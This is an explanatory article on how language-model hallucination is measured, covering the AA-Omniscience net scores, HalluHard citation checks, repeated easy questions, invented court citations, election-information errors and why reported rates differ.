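When the benchmark began in November 2025, only three of 36 models had a net score above zero, led by Claude 4.1 Opus with 4.8. Jackson and colleagues point out that a model that never answered would have come fourth. GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, tied with Grok 4 for the best accuracy, 39%, but its hallucination rate was 81%. It therefore answered about 49% of all questions wrongly, which gave it a net score of about −10.

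The lead then changed hands several times:

| Period | Questions | Leader | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025, at launch | Original 6,000 | Claude 4.1 Opus | 4.8 |
| Shortly afterwards | Original 6,000 | Gemini 3 Pro | 13 |
| Earlier in 2026 | Original 6,000 | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 33 |
| Later in 2026 | Original 6,000 | GPT-6 Astra | 44 |
| Late 2026 | New set of 3,000 | Gemini 4 Carbon | 54 |

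The last row cannot be compared directly with the others. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* explains that the company halved the question set in version 1.1. It dropped questions that had become too easy and the 600 it had published, then added new ones and corrected others. It also uses a different model as the grader. Most models score lower on the new set, so easier questions do not explain Carbon's lead over the earlier scores. On the original questions alone, the best net score rose from 4.8 to 44 in less than a year.

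A model can raise its net score by answering more questions correctly or by guessing less, and companies' models have differed in which they do. The most accurate models of November 2025 had hallucination rates of 64% and 81%. In September 2026, Fable 5.1 reached 67.2% accuracy on the same questions, with a hallucination rate of 72.6%. It answered far more questions correctly than the earlier models, but on the rest it was about as likely as they were to give a wrong answer instead of declining. Compared with its predecessor, Fable 5, it got 1.8 more questions per hundred right and 1.8 more wrong, so their net scores were the same.

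Google's models showed the opposite trend. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reports that Gemini 3 Pro had a hallucination rate of 88% and beat Grok 4's accuracy by 14 points, which puts Gemini's accuracy at about 53%. It was therefore wrong on roughly 40% of all questions. Carbon, tested on a different set of questions, is only about six points more accurate, but it is wrong on about 5%. Nearly all of the improvement came from abstaining or answering partially instead of answering wrongly.

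This is strong evidence against the idea that a language model must fill every gap in its knowledge with something plausible. Carbon has no search engine or symbolic reasoner during this test, so whatever makes it hold back is in the model. But holding back leaves more than a third of the questions without a full answer. The ranking may change soon, since Google released another model, Gemini 4 Neon, in November.

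### Long answers with citations

Few users ask only for a number or a name. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tests longer conversations, in which a model has to explain something and cite its sources. It has 950 opening questions, with 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. In one legal question, a mechanic on trial for assault calls a witness to say that the mechanic had talked the night before about leaving to visit his mother 1,000 miles away. The model has to decide whether a court would admit the testimony. Another language model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions, so each conversation has three turns.

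Outside programming, an automated judge breaks each answer into separate claims and checks five of them. For each one, it searches the web for the cited source and reads the full text, including PDFs. The claim counts as a hallucination if the source doesn't exist, if the answer gets the source's details wrong, or if the source doesn't support the claim.

Asking the second question helps catch errors that are easy to miss. For example, a model cited the SimpleQA paper for the statement that the test covers "time-sensitive knowledge". The paper exists and the reference was accurate, but the test's questions must have answers that do not change over time.

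The table gives the percentage of hallucinations for two of the strongest models of early 2026:

| Subject | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 with web search | GPT-5.2 with thinking | GPT-5.2 with thinking and web search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal | 44.8 | 33.0 | 33.5 | 35.6 |
| Research | 84.0 | 29.6 | 75.3 | 52.6 |
| Medical | 85.6 | 29.2 | 74.0 | 48.8 |
| Programming | 25.7 | 29.0 | 32.2 | 15.8 |
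| Average | 60.0 | 30.2 | 53.8 | 38.2 |

Web search halved Claude's average but did not help GPT-5.2 on legal cases or Claude on programming. It prevented invented sources much better than misreported ones. On research questions, the share of Claude's claims with a faulty reference fell from 38.6% to 7.0%, while the share that the source did not support fell from 83.9% to 29.5%. For GPT-5.2, unsupported claims fell only from 73.8% to 51.6%. Fan and colleagues suggest that this is partly because the models could not open PDFs from the links they found. Many papers are available mainly as PDFs, and a model that has seen only a title and a summary will tend to fill in the details.

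A true claim counts as a hallucination here if the cited source doesn't contain it, so a figure of 60% doesn't mean that 60% of what Claude wrote was false. Such a claim still fails a reader who relies on the citation. For the programming figures, the judge instead looks for packages, functions or arguments that don't exist, and a single one marks the whole reply as a hallucination. The average in the last row therefore mixes a share of claims with a share of replies.

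In the three subjects with citations, the rate tended to rise as a conversation went on. A model's earlier replies remain in its input, and between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in the first turn reappeared later. In programming the rate fell, apparently because users' questions narrow from building a whole program to fixing one function.

More reasoning helped, but not consistently. On legal cases, GPT-5.2's rate was 46.4% with no reasoning, 28.8% at the low setting, 33.5% at medium and 25.7% at high. Longer reasoning tends to produce longer answers with more references, which creates more chances for error.

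Fan and colleagues also ran a smaller test of 350 short questions, some about obscure but real artworks and papers and others about works they had made up. The models abstained more often on the invented works and hallucinated more often about the obscure real ones. This fits Anthropic's account of Claude 3.5 Haiku, in which the model refuses by default but a familiar name can switch the refusal off. An obscure real title, unlike an invented one, may be just familiar enough to do this and lead the model to guess.

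### Easy questions, asked repeatedly

On the easy questions of *Humanity's First Exam*, the five best models scored 96% to 98% on single tries. They averaged 86% on a stricter measure, which requires 16 correct answers in a row, four to each of four variants of a question.

That drop is smaller than random errors would produce. If a model is right 97% of the time and its errors fall at random, it will get 16 answers in a row right only about 61% of the time. The actual figure is 86%, so the errors must cluster in about one group of questions in seven, where the model is wrong about a fifth of the time. Within such a group, it may err occasionally on every variant, or it may always fail one of the four variants. Asking the same question again would help a user spot the first kind of error but not the second.

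### Court filings and election questions

Benchmarks use questions that researchers chose. In real use, the best-documented falsehoods are invented court citations. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher, keeps a public database of court decisions that deal with material AI made up, mostly citations to nonexistent cases. It grew from a few early cases like the ones Lenat and Marcus cited in 2023 to several hundred by the end of 2025.

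The growth in incidents shows that the problem did not go away as models improved. It doesn't show whether models invent cases more or less often than before, because the count also depends on how many AI-assisted documents lawyers file. Suppose lawyers file 100,000 such documents in one year and 1,000 contain a fake case. The next year they file 400,000 and 2,000 contain one. The count has doubled even though the rate has fallen from 1% to 0.5%.

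Nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepare with chatbots, since they rarely disclose it, so the database can't be used to calculate an error rate. The count of fake citations is also incomplete, because the database includes one only if somebody notices it and a court then writes about it. The count can therefore rise because judges and opposing lawyers are checking more carefully. Each entry records a failure by a person as well as by a model, because someone filed the document without looking up the cases.

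Before the US midterm elections, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good asked seven chatbots about voting logistics. NPR reported in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (November 2026) that 14% of the answers in October were wrong or outdated. The rate was about one in three for Claude, one in four for Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT. Anthropic said that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface, but the nonprofit says it got comparable results on the web interface. Microsoft said it had since improved Copilot's answers on elections.

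This is closer to everyday use than a question about coal coke, and an error could keep someone from voting. But the 14% rate is for questions the nonprofit chose, which may not match what voters ask. It also includes answers that were once true. A model that memorised an old deadline will get the new one wrong, however well it reasons, unless it looks the date up or abstains. Claude did poorly on this test, while Fable had record accuracy on AA-Omniscience, which suggests that a ranking on one kind of question may not hold for another.

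### Why the figures disagree

Results for OpenAI's GPT-5 family illustrate how far apart the measurements can be. The first two come from earlier tests that Fan and colleagues cite:

| Test | What the figure counts | Web search | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact | False claims in long answers on well-documented topics | No | About 1% |
| SimpleQA | Short questions without a right answer | Yes | About 5% |
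| HalluHard | Claims that fail the citation check, and replies with invented code | No | 65% |
| AA-Omniscience, November 2025 | Wrong answers among all answers that were not right | No | 81% |

The settings differ a little from row to row, but most of the spread comes from the tests, and the choice of questions matters a great deal. LongFact uses subjects that the web covers thoroughly, while HalluHard uses subjects chosen because web coverage is thin. Artificial Analysis removes questions that have become too easy, so models are bound to look worse on its test than in everyday use. Scores can differ widely even between two tests of short facts recalled from memory. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that Gemini 3 Pro got 72.1% right on SimpleQA Verified, but the model got only about 53% right on AA-Omniscience.

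Much of the remaining difference comes from the choice of denominator. GPT-5's 81% hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience becomes 49% as a share of all questions, or 56% as a share of answers that were clearly right or wrong. None of these is the "real" rate. Someone choosing a model for a help desk, where every question gets a reply, may care most about the share of all questions. A researcher studying how well a model declines questions it can't answer correctly will prefer the hallucination rate.

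A model that makes few errors per claim can still produce many documents that contain an error. If each claim in a report has a 1% chance of being false, and the errors are independent, a report with 50 claims has about a 39% chance of containing at least one false claim. Artificial Analysis scores whole documents in its version of a legal benchmark from the company Harvey, where a document that otherwise passes gets no credit if it contains a single material hallucination.

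A model's measured error rate depends on how often it abstains as well as on what it knows. AA-Omniscience explicitly allows models to abstain and rewards them for it, whereas HalluHard prompts models for an explanation with citations, which pressures them to supply some. Fan and colleagues found that models abstained much more on short questions than in long answers. A low error rate on short questions therefore doesn't guarantee a low one in long answers.

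Finally, a language model does most of the grading, and it makes mistakes. On more than 120 claims from ten replies, HalluHard's judge agreed with human annotators 97% of the time about whether a reference was real, but only 87.9% of the time about whether it supported the claim. The two annotators agreed with each other 92.5% of the time on the second question. With that much disagreement, a gap of two or three points between models on HalluHard means little, but grading errors alone can't explain a fall from 60% to 30%.
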